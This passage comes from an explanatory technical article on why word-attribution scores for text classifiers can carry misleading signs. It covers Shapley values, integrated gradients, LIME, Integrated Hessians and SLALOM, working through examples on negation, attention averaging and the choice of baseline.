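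Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, here the empty text, to the full text. It then multiplies the average by the change in the input. Along the path, g and n both equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for "good" is the integral of 2 − 3t over that range, or 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, which is also its Shapley value. As Dhamdhere and colleagues explain, Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that integrating the gradient along this diagonal always gives the Shapley value when the formula extends the on-off margins in this way. In practice, integrated gradients follows a path through word embeddings, where the margin can curve in other ways, so its scores can differ from the Shapley values.

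LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for partial texts. If all four texts count equally, the best slope for "good" is the average of its two effects, +2 and −1, which is again +0.5. The fitted model gives "not good" a margin of −0.75 instead of −1.5. It is off by 0.75 on each of the four texts, a quarter of the size of the interaction, because a linear model cannot represent the term gn.

LIME normally gives more weight to partial texts that resemble the original, and this weighting can change the sign of a word's score. If the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word has 0.5, and the empty text has 0.1, the score for "good" becomes −0.4.

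| Measure | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | +2 | −0.5 |
| Removal effect | −1 | −3.5 |
| Gradient | −1 | −3.5 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.5 | −2 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | +0.5 | −2 |
| Linear fit, weights as above | −0.4 | −2.9 |

Three methods give +0.5 because they all compute the same average for two words, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. With three words, their results can differ. If the margin changes by some amount only when three particular words are all present, the Shapley value gives each word a third of that amount, while the equally weighted fit gives each a quarter.

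A Shapley sign is safe under one condition. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) proves that if a word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text contains, its Shapley value cannot be negative. The converse is false, since "good" has a positive Shapley value but lowers the margin next to "not".

Readers can check this condition by hand in one of their examples. They had a language model, BART-Large-MNLI, assign a company to one of six sectors based on a sentence calling it a leading "AI lending marketplace". The model's probability for the technology sector was 0.24 with neither "AI" nor "lending", 0.82 with only "AI", 0.05 with only "lending" and 0.56 with both. "AI" therefore adds 0.58 by itself and 0.51 next to "lending", so its Shapley value of about +0.55 has the right sign in both contexts. "Lending" lowers the probability in both. The words interact more strongly for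 the finance sector, where "lending" adds 0.66 by itself but only 0.30 next to "AI", though its effect is still positive in both cases.

With two words to explain, four runs of the model cover every context. Ten words would need 1,024 runs, so most explanations of longer texts use only a sample of contexts. Readers cannot tell from a word's average effect alone whether the effect had the same sign in every context.

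### "Not bad" and the score of "not"

Suppose the same classifier gives "bad" a margin of −2 and "not bad" a margin of +1, while "not" stays at −0.5. The interaction is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = +3.5.

Adding "not" to "bad" raises the margin by 3. The Shapley value of "not" is therefore the average of −0.5 and +3, or +1.25, compared with −2 in "not good". "Bad" has a Shapley value of −0.25 but a removal effect of +1.5, so it also has a sign violation, in the opposite direction from "good".

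No fixed score for "not" can be right in both phrases. Its removal effect is −3.5 in "not good" and +3 in "not bad", so any nonzero score has the wrong sign in one of them, and a score of zero would wrongly suggest that the most influential word in both has no effect. Averaging scores over a dataset does not help, because the sign of the average depends on how often each phrase appears. The two Shapley values average −0.375 when each phrase is counted once, but the average would be about +0.44 in a collection with three times as many "not bad"s as "not good"s.

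A score computed separately for each text can differ between "not good" and "not bad". The sign on "not" would then be correct in both phrases, but the signs on "good" and "bad" would still depend on the scoring method.

### Recurrent networks and contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) was an early demonstration that trained networks learn such interactions. It studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard for text classification before transformers replaced it. An LSTM carries a memory from word to word. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add.

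Contextual decomposition starts from a chosen phrase and splits the network's memory at every step into two parts, β and γ. β holds what comes from the phrase alone, and γ holds everything that involves other words. This split is difficult because each gate is a sigmoid of a sum that combines contributions from words inside and outside the phrase. The method therefore divides each gate's value among the terms of its sum, then multiplies out the products of gates and memory. Products that involve only the phrase and the network's fixed biases go into β, while those that mix the phrase with an outside word go into γ. After the last word, the output weights turn β into the phrase's score.

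If F were the network, the term −3gn would go into γ when the chosen phrase is "good", so "good" would keep its score of +2 even inside "not good".

Murdoch and colleagues found this behaviour in a network trained on Yelp reviews. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four older methods, including integrated gradients and leaving one word out, scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. The researchers then searched the reviews for short phrases that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. The older methods gave positive and negative parts nearly the same distribution of scores, while contextual decomposition separated them.

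Murdoch and colleagues counted the older methods' results as failures, which is too harsh on leave-one-out. That method measures the effect of removing a word, and deleting "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" may well raise the margin, just as deleting "good" from "not good" does. A minus sign would then be correct. They also compared single-word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, and contextual decomposition had the highest correlation on film reviews (0.76, against 0.51 for leave-one-out). Those coefficients give each word one score regardless of context, so this comparison also favours a method that isolates the word's own effect.

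Their test on longer phrases is more convincing. They collected film reviews containing a phrase, between a third and two thirds of the review's length, that people had labelled with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. One review, for example, begins by praising an actress and ends by complaining about her choices. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. They also measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative phrases, from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

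The 87% may be partly due to the baseline, which was a sequence of full stops. Integrated gradients scores add up to the text's output minus the baseline's, so a baseline with a high output lowers the scores. However, a uniform downward shift would not change the separation statistic, so it would not explain why that statistic is as low as 0.33.

A further experiment with the film reviews gives the clearest evidence about "not". Murdoch and colleagues measured the interaction in phrases that begin with a negation by taking the score of the whole phrase and subtracting the scores of the negation and of what it negates. The interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" and for phrases like "isn't very interesting" lay near opposite ends of the range of all interactions in short phrases. The trained network had learned both of the patterns in the invented margins above. Leave-one-out also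 captured some of these interactions, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

### Transformers and Integrated Hessians

Contextual decomposition relies on the network's internal equations, and nobody had an easy way to apply it to transformers. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) proposed Integrated Hessians, which needs only derivatives. A word's integrated gradients score depends on the whole input, so the method applies integrated gradients again, to the score itself. This second step divides the score of "good" into a part due to "not" and a remainder, which they call the main effect of "good".

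For F, the score of "good" is 2g − 1.5gn. Applying integrated gradients again to this score assigns −0.75 to "not" and +1.25 to "good", which add up to the original +0.5. The score of "not" splits the same way, with −0.75 assigned to "good" and −1.25 to "not". The two interaction parts, −0.75 each, add up to −1.5, which is half of the −3 in the formula. The other half stays in the main effects, +1.25 and −1.25.

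A word's main effect therefore differs from its effect alone, and can have the opposite sign. "Not" lowers the margin by 0.5 when it stands alone, but its main effect in "not bad" is −0.5 + 3.5/4, or about +0.4.

Janizek and colleagues tried the method on DistilBERT, a small transformer, after training it to classify film reviews. In one review, "nonprofessional" had a negative main effect, but its interactions with the surrounding words outweighed it and made the word's total score positive. A reader who saw only the total would take "nonprofessional" for praise. If words interact only in pairs, as in F, it follows that the word's effect alone must be even more negative than its main effect, and that its removal effect must be positive. The total therefore has the right sign for predicting the effect of deleting the word from this review, but not for describing the word in general.

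"Painfully" behaved similarly in "painfully funny". It had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny".

Whether "not" has such an effect depends on the model as well as the language. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to DistilBERT and to a simpler convolutional network. DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, mostly because of negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The convolutional network has not learned to reverse "bad", so a minus sign on "not" would reflect that failure, though it might look like a defect in the explanation.

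Other interactions had no obvious interpretation, such as the negative one between "a" and "good" and the positive one between "this" and "english". Janizek and colleagues suggest that these may come from gaps in the training data or from effects among three or more words, which a method limited to pairs cannot represent.

### Negation in current language models

The problem persists in larger models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, point out that in many accounts of language models, each word independently supports the answer, as "Colosseum" and "country" both support "Italy". "Not" cannot work this way because it can apply to any concept, so by itself it carries no information about which answer is right.

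Six open-weight models were tested on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. For example, one prompt asked for an animal that is not an amphibian. The models scored the right answer above the wrong one in 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it. The negation still shifted the two answers' relative scores in the correct direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change which answer scored higher.

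This study did not compute word scores, but its results limit what a faithful score for "not" could be. If the margin is the score for "mammal" minus the score for "frog", adding "not" before "amphibian" should raise the margin, and adding "not" before "mammal" should lower it. The models nearly always moved the margin in the correct direction. When they do so in both cases, the sign of "not" depends on the next word. The results also show that a sign can correctly indicate which way a word moves the margin even when the model's final answer is wrong.

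Zhou and colleagues then examined the internal workings of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the concept that follows. Later layers build a joint representation of the negated concept, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". To a lesser extent, the models also suppress the concept itself. When a model answered incorrectly, attention in the later layers was often promoting words merely associated with the concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Restricting that attention raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The joint representation is in effect the gn term of the formula. It is built at one position from two words, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

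Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar weakness in eight models, including the commercial Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, for example by asking what is not the capital of Spain. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

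The two studies reached different conclusions about the main mechanism of negation. In four open models, Yoon and colleagues found that when negation succeeds, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. Zhou and colleagues found that building a representation of the negated concept matters more than suppression. Both may be right about their own cases, because one set of prompts mostly negates a category and the other negates a fact with a single answer.

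Yoon and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of one model, negation shifted the hidden vector at the end of the prompt in much the same direction across examples (the average cosine similarity to the mean shift was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction). Subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. So "not" has something like a fixed effect inside the model, but later layers turn it into support for different answers depending on the question. For example, "not" should count for "Paris" when the question is about Spain and against it when the question is about France. Models did worse when their favoured alternative was also the answer they had to avoid.

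Highlighting only the most important words does not solve the problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which compares word scores for Llama sentiment classifiers, includes a negative review with the phrase "very little positive" and notes that "positive" would mislead without the words before it. The paper's proposed method highlighted all three words, which helps, but the display showed only which words scored in the top tenth, not the sign of the phrase.

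### When the interaction's own sign misleads

The signs of interactions are easy to misread too, so printing interactions next to word scores is an imperfect remedy. Suppose the margin is −2 with "bad" alone, −2.5 with "awful" alone, −3 with both and 0 with neither. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2.5 + 0 = +1.5. It is positive, even though the words are unfavourable both alone and together, because the second word lowers the margin by less than it would alone.

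Janizek and colleagues found that DistilBERT's confidence that "a bad movie" was negative was 0.9981, and that adding another three insulting adjectives raised it only to 0.9984. The adjectives interacted positively with one another because each mattered less when the others were present.

The choice of scale can produce the same pattern in a model with no interaction on the margin. Suppose the effects of "bad" and "awful" add, so that the margin is 0 with neither word, −2 with "bad", −2.5 with "awful" and −4.5 with both. The probabilities of the positive class are then 0.50, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.01. The interaction is about +0.32 in probability but exactly zero on the margin. The sigmoid never reverses the sign of one word's removal effect, but it can create an interaction or change its sign. Anyone reporting interactions needs to state which scale they used.

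Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object to showing readers a positive number for a pair like "bad" and "awful". They argue that earlier methods conflate the strength of an interaction with the direction in which the words move the output. Their system, Archipelago, uses interactions only to decide which words belong together. It squares each interaction, which removes the sign, and averages the squares over two contexts, the actual text and a neutral baseline. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. A group's score is the output with only that group present minus the output for the baseline. The score for "bad" and "awful" is −3.

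Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair +1.5 and gives each word its effect alone, −2 and −2.5, so the three numbers add up to the same −3. For "not good", it gives +2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and −3 to the pair. These numbers are fine if a reader sees all of them and knows what each one measures. But the objection by Tsang and colleagues applies to a display that picks out the strongest interactions and colours positive ones green, because a reader would see "bad, awful" in green.

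Dhamdhere and colleagues did not treat a pair's sign as its direction either. They studied a convolutional network trained on film reviews. In a sentence about excellent singers and a good-looking diva, they found a pair of words whose interaction opposed the words' own effects. They listed this among the patterns their index is meant to reveal.

Archipelago's group score for "very bad", computed in isolation, would be negative even in "not very bad", unless the method detects that "not" interacts with the other two words and merges all three. The merged phrase then gets one sensible sign, but there are no separate signs for its parts. In a long sentence where most words interact, merging could leave one sign for most of the sentence.

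An interaction's sign can also change with the rest of the text. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least two of three favourable words are present, and 0 otherwise. If the third word is absent, the interaction of the first two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because the output is 1 only when both are present. If the third word is present, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either of the first two is enough. The older Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally, so it is zero for every pair. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to the case without the third word, so it is +1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer +1/3 because a model of this kind depends entirely on words acting together, which a zero would hide. As with single words, the average doesn't show that the effect is positive in some texts and negative in others.

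### What stands in for an absent word

All of these calculations compare a text that contains a word with one that does not. The second text can omit the word or replace it with a different word, a blank or a vector of zeros. This choice can determine the sign of the word's score even in the simplest models. In the earlier three-word logistic regression, "plot" has a weight of +0.2, so deleting it gives it a score of +0.2. Replacing it with "great" (weight +2.0) gives it a score of 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8, and replacing it with "boring" (weight −1.5) gives it a score of 0.2 + 1.5 = +1.7.

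Methods that pick substitutes automatically can choose words that, like "great", are not neutral. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines two common methods. Random substitutes come from other texts in the dataset and may not fit the sentence. Conditional substitutes come from a language model that fills the gap to match the words still visible, so the text reads naturally.

Lu gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labelled negative. In Lu's reference ranking, only "confusing" supported that label more than "plot" did. One comparison using conditional stand-ins was between "plot is fun but brief" and "practice is fun but brief". The probability of the negative class was 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 with "practice", so "plot" appeared to count strongly against the negative label. In another comparison, which used a sentence ending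 in "vague", the probability was 0.71 with "plot" and 0.82 with "script". Both comparisons gave "plot" a minus sign, whereas the reference ranking implied a plus.

These minus signs are accurate as comparisons. Compared with "practice", the word "plot" made this classifier less likely to predict the negative class. The signs mislead only readers who take the score to describe "plot" by itself. A fluent replacement word has its own meaning and its own interactions with the rest of the sentence, and the original word's score includes the effects of both with their signs reversed.

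Lu proposes giving more weight to stand-ins that tell the classifier little about the class. The method scores how uncertain the classifier is, from 0 to 1, when it sees only the stand-in, and multiplies the output for the replaced text by that score. Across five datasets, random stand-ins adjusted this way usually did better than the other versions in tests of which words matter most.

The adjustment is less suitable for signs. The score is the output for the original text minus the output for the replaced text, and the adjustment shrinks only the second. Suppose that replacing a word changes nothing, so both texts have a probability of 0.9 for the predicted class, and that the stand-in's uncertainty is 0.5. The adjustment halves the second probability, so the word scores 0.9 − 0.45 = +0.45 despite having no effect. Lu's tests ranked words by importance, so they might not expose this shift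 towards plus signs.

Another common choice is a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with one, on the grounds that zeros and averages can add signals to the input that were absent from the model's training. The concern is reasonable, but a mask token is neutral only if the model treats it as neutral. Many generative language models are trained without one, so users should check how it affects the output.

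Chen and Guo wrote their neutral text by hand. To explain a sentence about strong quarterly earnings, they removed "strong" and replaced "earnings" with "financial statement". They confirmed that FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, scored the result close to zero (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). "Strong" received a score of 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. With "stable" in place of "strong", the score for "earnings" rose to 0.34, because "stable" is vague without a noun that investors care about. A hand-written baseline takes effort and fits only one sentence, but readers can see exactly what is being compared.

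Papers outside text classification take the same view of the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, and that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores, although changing the baseline made little difference to faithfulness in the paper's tests. For a word score, this means stating what replaced the word and, if the sign matters, repeating the calculation with a second replacement. If "plot" is positive compared with a blank and negative compared with "practice", the explanation should give both results, because each sign holds only for its own comparison.

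## Why adding a favourable word can lower the score in attention models

Suppose an attention classifier scores a review containing only the word "excellent", which has a value of 4. A lone word gets all the attention, so with a bias of zero the class margin is 4. Adding "decent", which has a value of 1, lowers the margin to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 if the two words get equal attention. "Decent" has a positive value and a contribution of +0.5, but its removal effect is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

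The margin falls only because half of the weight on "excellent" moves to "decent"; no negation is involved. Premise 3, that adding a word does not rescale the effects of the words already there, is therefore false for this classifier.

### Which words pull the margin down

Call the margin of the full text F and the margin without the word R. If the word has attention weight α and value v, and the encoder treats each word separately, then

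F = α × v + (1 − α) × R

removal effect = F − R = α × (v − R)

Since α is positive, a word raises the margin only if its value is higher than the margin of the rest of the text. "Decent" therefore lowers the margin when added to "excellent", but raises it from −1 to 0 when added to "dull", which has a value of −1 and receives equal attention. Similarly, an unfavourable word can raise the margin. Adding "dull" to a review that says only "terrible" (value −4) raises it from −4 to −2.5, again with equal attention. The sign of a word's value can therefore mislead when the word is mild and the rest of the text is strongly worded.

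Every text has some of these words, unless all its words have the same value. If a word's weight is reduced slightly instead of the word being deleted, the margin changes at a rate of α × (v − F), which has the same sign as the removal effect. Over all the words, these rates sum to F − F = 0, so if some are positive, others must be negative, even in a review that contains only praise. In the two-word review, the removal effects are +1.5 and −1.5, while the contributions are +2 and +0.5.

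The sign of a word's contribution also depends on whether the bias is kept separate or added to the word values. Because the attention weights sum to one, adding the bias to every word's value and setting the bias to zero leaves the classifier unchanged. With a bias of −2, this changes a word's value from +1 to −1, but removing the word has the same effect on the score either way.

Replacing a word can hide the averaging effect. If a placeholder with a value of zero and the same attention replaces "decent", the margin drops from 2.5 to 2, so "decent" scores +0.5 instead of −1.5. The LIME procedure that Lopardo and colleagues analysed replaces words in this way. Their gradient formula does compare the word with the rest of the text, since one of its two terms contains the word's value minus the attention-weighted average of all the values.

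Real classifiers sometimes give a lower score when praise is added, as in the "decent" example. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added phrases such as "You are extraordinary" to tweets about airlines. The sentiment score fell by more than 0.1 in 12.6% of cases for Microsoft's commercial classifier, 12.4% for Google's and 1.4% for Amazon's. Adding an insult raised Google's score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The researchers examined only inputs and outputs, so their results cannot establish that averaging was the cause. On the praise test, the score fell by more than 0.1 in 0.2% of cases for BERT and 10.2% for RoBERTa, two research models with nearly the same architecture, so training must matter too.

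### Why a transformer without position information cannot add

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result for transformers in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An additive model sums one weight per word, as logistic regression on word counts does, though the weight may also depend on the word's position. They showed that no choice of parameters makes a single-layer transformer equal to such a model for all texts, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first word.

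The proof uses a text that repeats one word, say "perfect", k times. All the copies have the same embedding, so they get the same raw attention, and the softmax gives each a weight of 1/k. Each copy supplies the same vector to the average, so the average equals that vector for any k. The rest of the layer computes the margin from this average and the embedding at the position where the classifier reads its answer, where the word is also "perfect". Neither input depends on k, so the margin is the same for one copy and for twenty. In an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, the margin would grow with each copy, to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on.

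The result holds however complicated the later computation is, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. It also holds with several attention heads, since each one computes the same kind of average, and with any number of layers. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector regardless of k, so the second layer starts from the same situation as the first. In models like GPT-2, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but the average of identical vectors is still that same vector.

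Research on counting has found the same limit. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that a transformer without position information or a mask that hides later words represents "10" and "1100" identically, because the proportions of the digits match. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that averaging can still reveal what fraction of a text's items are of some kind. A classifier of this type could measure the share of favourable words in a review but not their number.

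### How far the proof reaches

The theorem makes two assumptions that don't hold for ordinary models. Leemann and colleagues leave out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position. They also treat the special classification token that BERT places before every text as an ordinary word. When that token precedes k copies of "perfect", the token's share of the attention shrinks as k grows, so the average depends on k and the proof no longer applies. Yehudai and colleagues likewise note that the limit disappears if a position signal marks just the last item.

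Leemann and colleagues reply that a real model would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more possible texts than cases a network of BERT's size can store. This argument is much weaker than the proof, because a network can compute the sum of the word weights by multiplying their average by the length of the text, without storing an answer for each text.

That is still hard to do accurately. One of Yehudai and colleagues' constructions for counting has to compute 1/x, which requires a feed-forward network whose width grows in proportion to the maximum text length. Another avoids this but needs embeddings with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The first requirement is hard to meet for long documents but easier for a 200-word review, since BERT's feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units.

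*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found a different limit, caused by rounding. In one class of transformers that compute with finite precision, adding another copy of a repeated token eventually stops changing the next-token prediction, though earlier copies can still affect it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained classifiers with position information add or average word scores.

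### Training transformers on data that add up

Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which each word adds a fixed weight to the log odds of the positive class. It has ten words, with weights including 1.5 for "perfect", 0.6 for "good", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". Each text is a random sequence of about 15 words, and they drew its label using the log odds given by the sum of its weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on these texts, with positional embeddings and, for BERT, the classification token.

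They then gave the trained models texts that repeated "perfect". Simple fully connected networks raised the margin with each copy, roughly as they should. The transformers' output stayed almost constant, and extra layers did not help. One four-layer BERT model gave these margins:

| Text | Margin |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

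No additive model fits this table, even with a different weight for each position. To match the first two rows, such a model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, so it would give "worst perfect" a margin of −2.6. The equal-weight average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, which is very close to the actual output.

Shapley values for the repeated word change with the length of the text for the same reason. The copies are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of a constant total, and that share shrinks as the number of copies grows. For BERT and GPT-2, the Shapley value of "perfect" was above its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones.

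### SLALOM's two numbers

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each word by two numbers instead of one. Their method, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model or SLALOM, imitates a classifier with the formula

class margin = sum over words of α × v

where α = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the words in the text)

The value v is the margin a word would produce alone. The importance s determines how much weight the word gets relative to the other words. In the opening example, "excellent" has v = 4, "decent" has v = 1, and both have the same importance.

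Unlike the sign of v, the sign of the importance s has no clear meaning. Adding the same constant to every importance leaves all the weights unchanged, so Leemann and colleagues fix the constant by requiring the importances to add up to a chosen total, such as zero. If the total is zero, some importances must be negative, which means only that those words get less weight than a word with an importance of zero.

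If a classifier follows the formula exactly, short texts are enough to recover both numbers. Running the classifier on each word alone gives the values. Running it on a pair then gives the first word's share of the attention:

share = (margin of the pair − value of the second word) / (value of the first word − value of the second word)

If "excellent decent" had a margin of 3.4 instead of 2.5, the share of "excellent" would be (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8, and its importance would exceed that of "decent" by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Doing this for a vocabulary of n words takes 2n − 1 runs. The calculation fails if both words in a pair have the same value, so the word being measured then has to be paired with another word.

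This minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit v and s to many outputs. SLALOM-eff runs the classifier on thousands of random pairs of words from the review, then adjusts v and s by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. SLALOM-fidel runs it on copies of the full review with a few random words deleted, and alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances and the best importances for fixed values. With 5,000 runs of the classifier, SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds to explain a text and SLALOM-fidel took 3.8, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for a common method of estimating Shapley values.

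SLALOM cannot represent every pattern because its output is an average, which always lies between its smallest and largest terms. In the earlier example, "not" had a margin of −0.5 and "good" had +2, so SLALOM could not give "not good" its margin of −1.5. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

They also offer a single "linearized" score per word, v × e^s. To derive it, they start from the rate α × (v − F) and drop F because it is the same for every word in the text. But α multiplies F and differs between words, so dropping F can change both the ranking and the signs. For "decent", the full expression is 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.75, while the linearized score is positive. The linearized score therefore hides the fact that adding a favourable word can lower the text's score, which readers can see by comparing v with the text's margin.

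### How SLALOM compares with Lin-TaSc

Lin-TaSc's single number u looks like a SLALOM value but is only one factor of it. In a Lin-TaSc classifier whose encoder treats each word separately, a word's value in the SLALOM sense is

v = bias + u × (embedding sum) × (w·h)

The importance corresponds to the word's raw attention before the softmax, which does not involve u. In the earlier Lin-TaSc table, where the bias was zero, "great" and "dull" both had u = −2. Their SLALOM values are +3 for "great" and −1 for "dull", the signs a reader would expect.

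The reversal that makes the signs of u arbitrary also leaves SLALOM values unchanged, because v is defined by the classifier's output, which stays the same. Anyone with Chrysostomou's drug-reaction classifier could check "withdrawal" by giving it a tweet that contains only that word. With a recurrent encoder, the result would apply only to the word in isolation.

Even a correct v does not determine how removing a word changes the margin, because Lin-TaSc's attention weights still sum to one. A word with a positive v lowers the margin of any text whose other words have a higher average v. The improved list for context-free Lin-TaSc models, which gives the product of all three factors instead of u, has the same limitation.

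### SLALOM on film reviews

The film-review experiments used two-layer models trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews, with accuracies of 0.90 for BERT, 0.88 for DistilBERT and 0.74 for GPT-2. Such data has no true list of word weights, so Leemann and colleagues compared the scores with weights from naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on how often each word occurs in each class. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for the values. The importances have no direction, so the researchers compared them with the size of the weights and found a correlation of 0.34.

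In one review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance. By itself it would produce a favourable prediction, but almost any other word would override it. A list with one score per word could not distinguish "the" from a mildly favourable word that the model weights heavily.

SLALOM also revealed a weakness in a BERT classifier. The words with high importance and strongly negative values included "anyway", "somehow", "however" and "surprised", which don't usually express complaints. The negative signs looked wrong to a reader, but they described the model correctly. Leemann and colleagues changed the prediction for a review from positive to negative with four small edits, which included adding such words and left the review's meaning essentially the same.

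Researchers tested how well the explanations predict the classifier's behaviour by deleting up to ten random words from a text and comparing the predicted change in output with the actual one. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competitor, a method that traces the output back through the network's layers. LIME and Shapley values did about as well as that competitor.

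The comparison probably overstates the benefit of having two numbers. SLALOM-fidel learned from texts with at most five words missing, which closely resemble the test texts, whereas LIME learns from texts that may be missing almost all their words. The comparison did not include a linear model fitted to the same texts as SLALOM-fidel, which would have separated the effect of the formula from the effect of the training texts.

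### Additive scores as a local summary

Someone could accept all of this and still use ordinary word scores. Most people want to know which words mattered in a particular text and don't need a formula that holds for every possible text. A single score per word may be accurate enough for that purpose.

The synthetic data support this defence more than the theorem would lead one to expect. Leemann and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to the transformers' outputs on ordinary texts from the dataset. The table gives the mean squared error for some of these models, in squared units of log odds.

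| Transformer | Linear model | Additive model with positions | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 2 layers | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

SLALOM had the lowest error for all twelve transformers tested, though only narrowly for some GPT-2 models. But the linear model was not bad. Its typical error, the square root of the figures in the table, was between 0.5 and 0.7. The true log odds of these texts have a standard deviation of about 2.4, which follows from the word weights and their frequencies. Most of the texts have between 10 and 20 words, and when length varies so little, a sum is roughly proportional to an average. Texts that repeat "perfect" break this pattern, which is why they expose the difference so clearly. (The model with positions includes the linear model as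 a special case, so its larger errors must come from how the researchers fitted it.)

Single scores also did well at finding the most influential words in film reviews. Leemann and colleagues deleted words in order of their scores and measured how far support for the predicted class fell, where higher results are better. Shapley values averaged 0.868 over the three models, SLALOM-fidel's linearized scores 0.866 and LIME 0.731. LIME's average was low mainly because of its result on GPT-2. On Yelp restaurant reviews, Shapley values reached 0.854 and the best version of SLALOM 0.801.

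Linear approximations are still common for language models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one to log odds using LASSO, which sets many weights to zero. It uses LASSO because a model often relies on only a few sources when it generates a passage, so the fit needs fewer runs than there are sources.

Approximations that include interactions can do better if there are enough runs to fit them. On long inputs, *SPEX* (2025) found its interaction-based method significantly more faithful than methods with one score per word. *ProxySPEX* (2025) compared LASSO with a successor to SPEX that needs fewer runs, on several tasks including film reviews of 256 to 512 words classified by DistilBERT. The successor found more influential words or sentences than LASSO on each dataset, but with the same limited number of runs, the original SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

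None of these tests checks the signs of mild words. A deletion test that starts with the highest scores mostly measures whether strong words such as "excellent" rank near the top, so a method can pass it while giving "decent" the wrong sign. A low average error does not guarantee the correct sign either, because a mild word's effect may be smaller than the error.

No single additive score works for every use, either. If "excellent" and "decent" are scored by their removal effects, +1.5 and −1.5, each score correctly predicts what deleting that word does, but the two add up to zero for a review with a margin of 2.5. Shapley values do add up to the review's margin minus that of an empty text, but the sign for "decent" depends on the empty text's margin. If that margin is 0, "decent" gets the average of +1 and −1.5, which is −0.25. If it is −1, "decent" gets +0.25.

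## Why correct weights in linear models can look wrong

Logistic regression on word counts involves no averaging or interactions, so the sign of a weight always shows which way the word shifts the prediction. Some signs still baffle readers, for two reasons. A weight may correct for other words instead of reflecting the word's own association with the class, which violates premise 4. Or the association may be real but contrary to what readers expect, because they think of the word's usual meaning rather than the phrases reviewers use it in. In that case, premise 5 fails.

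### Words that cancel noise

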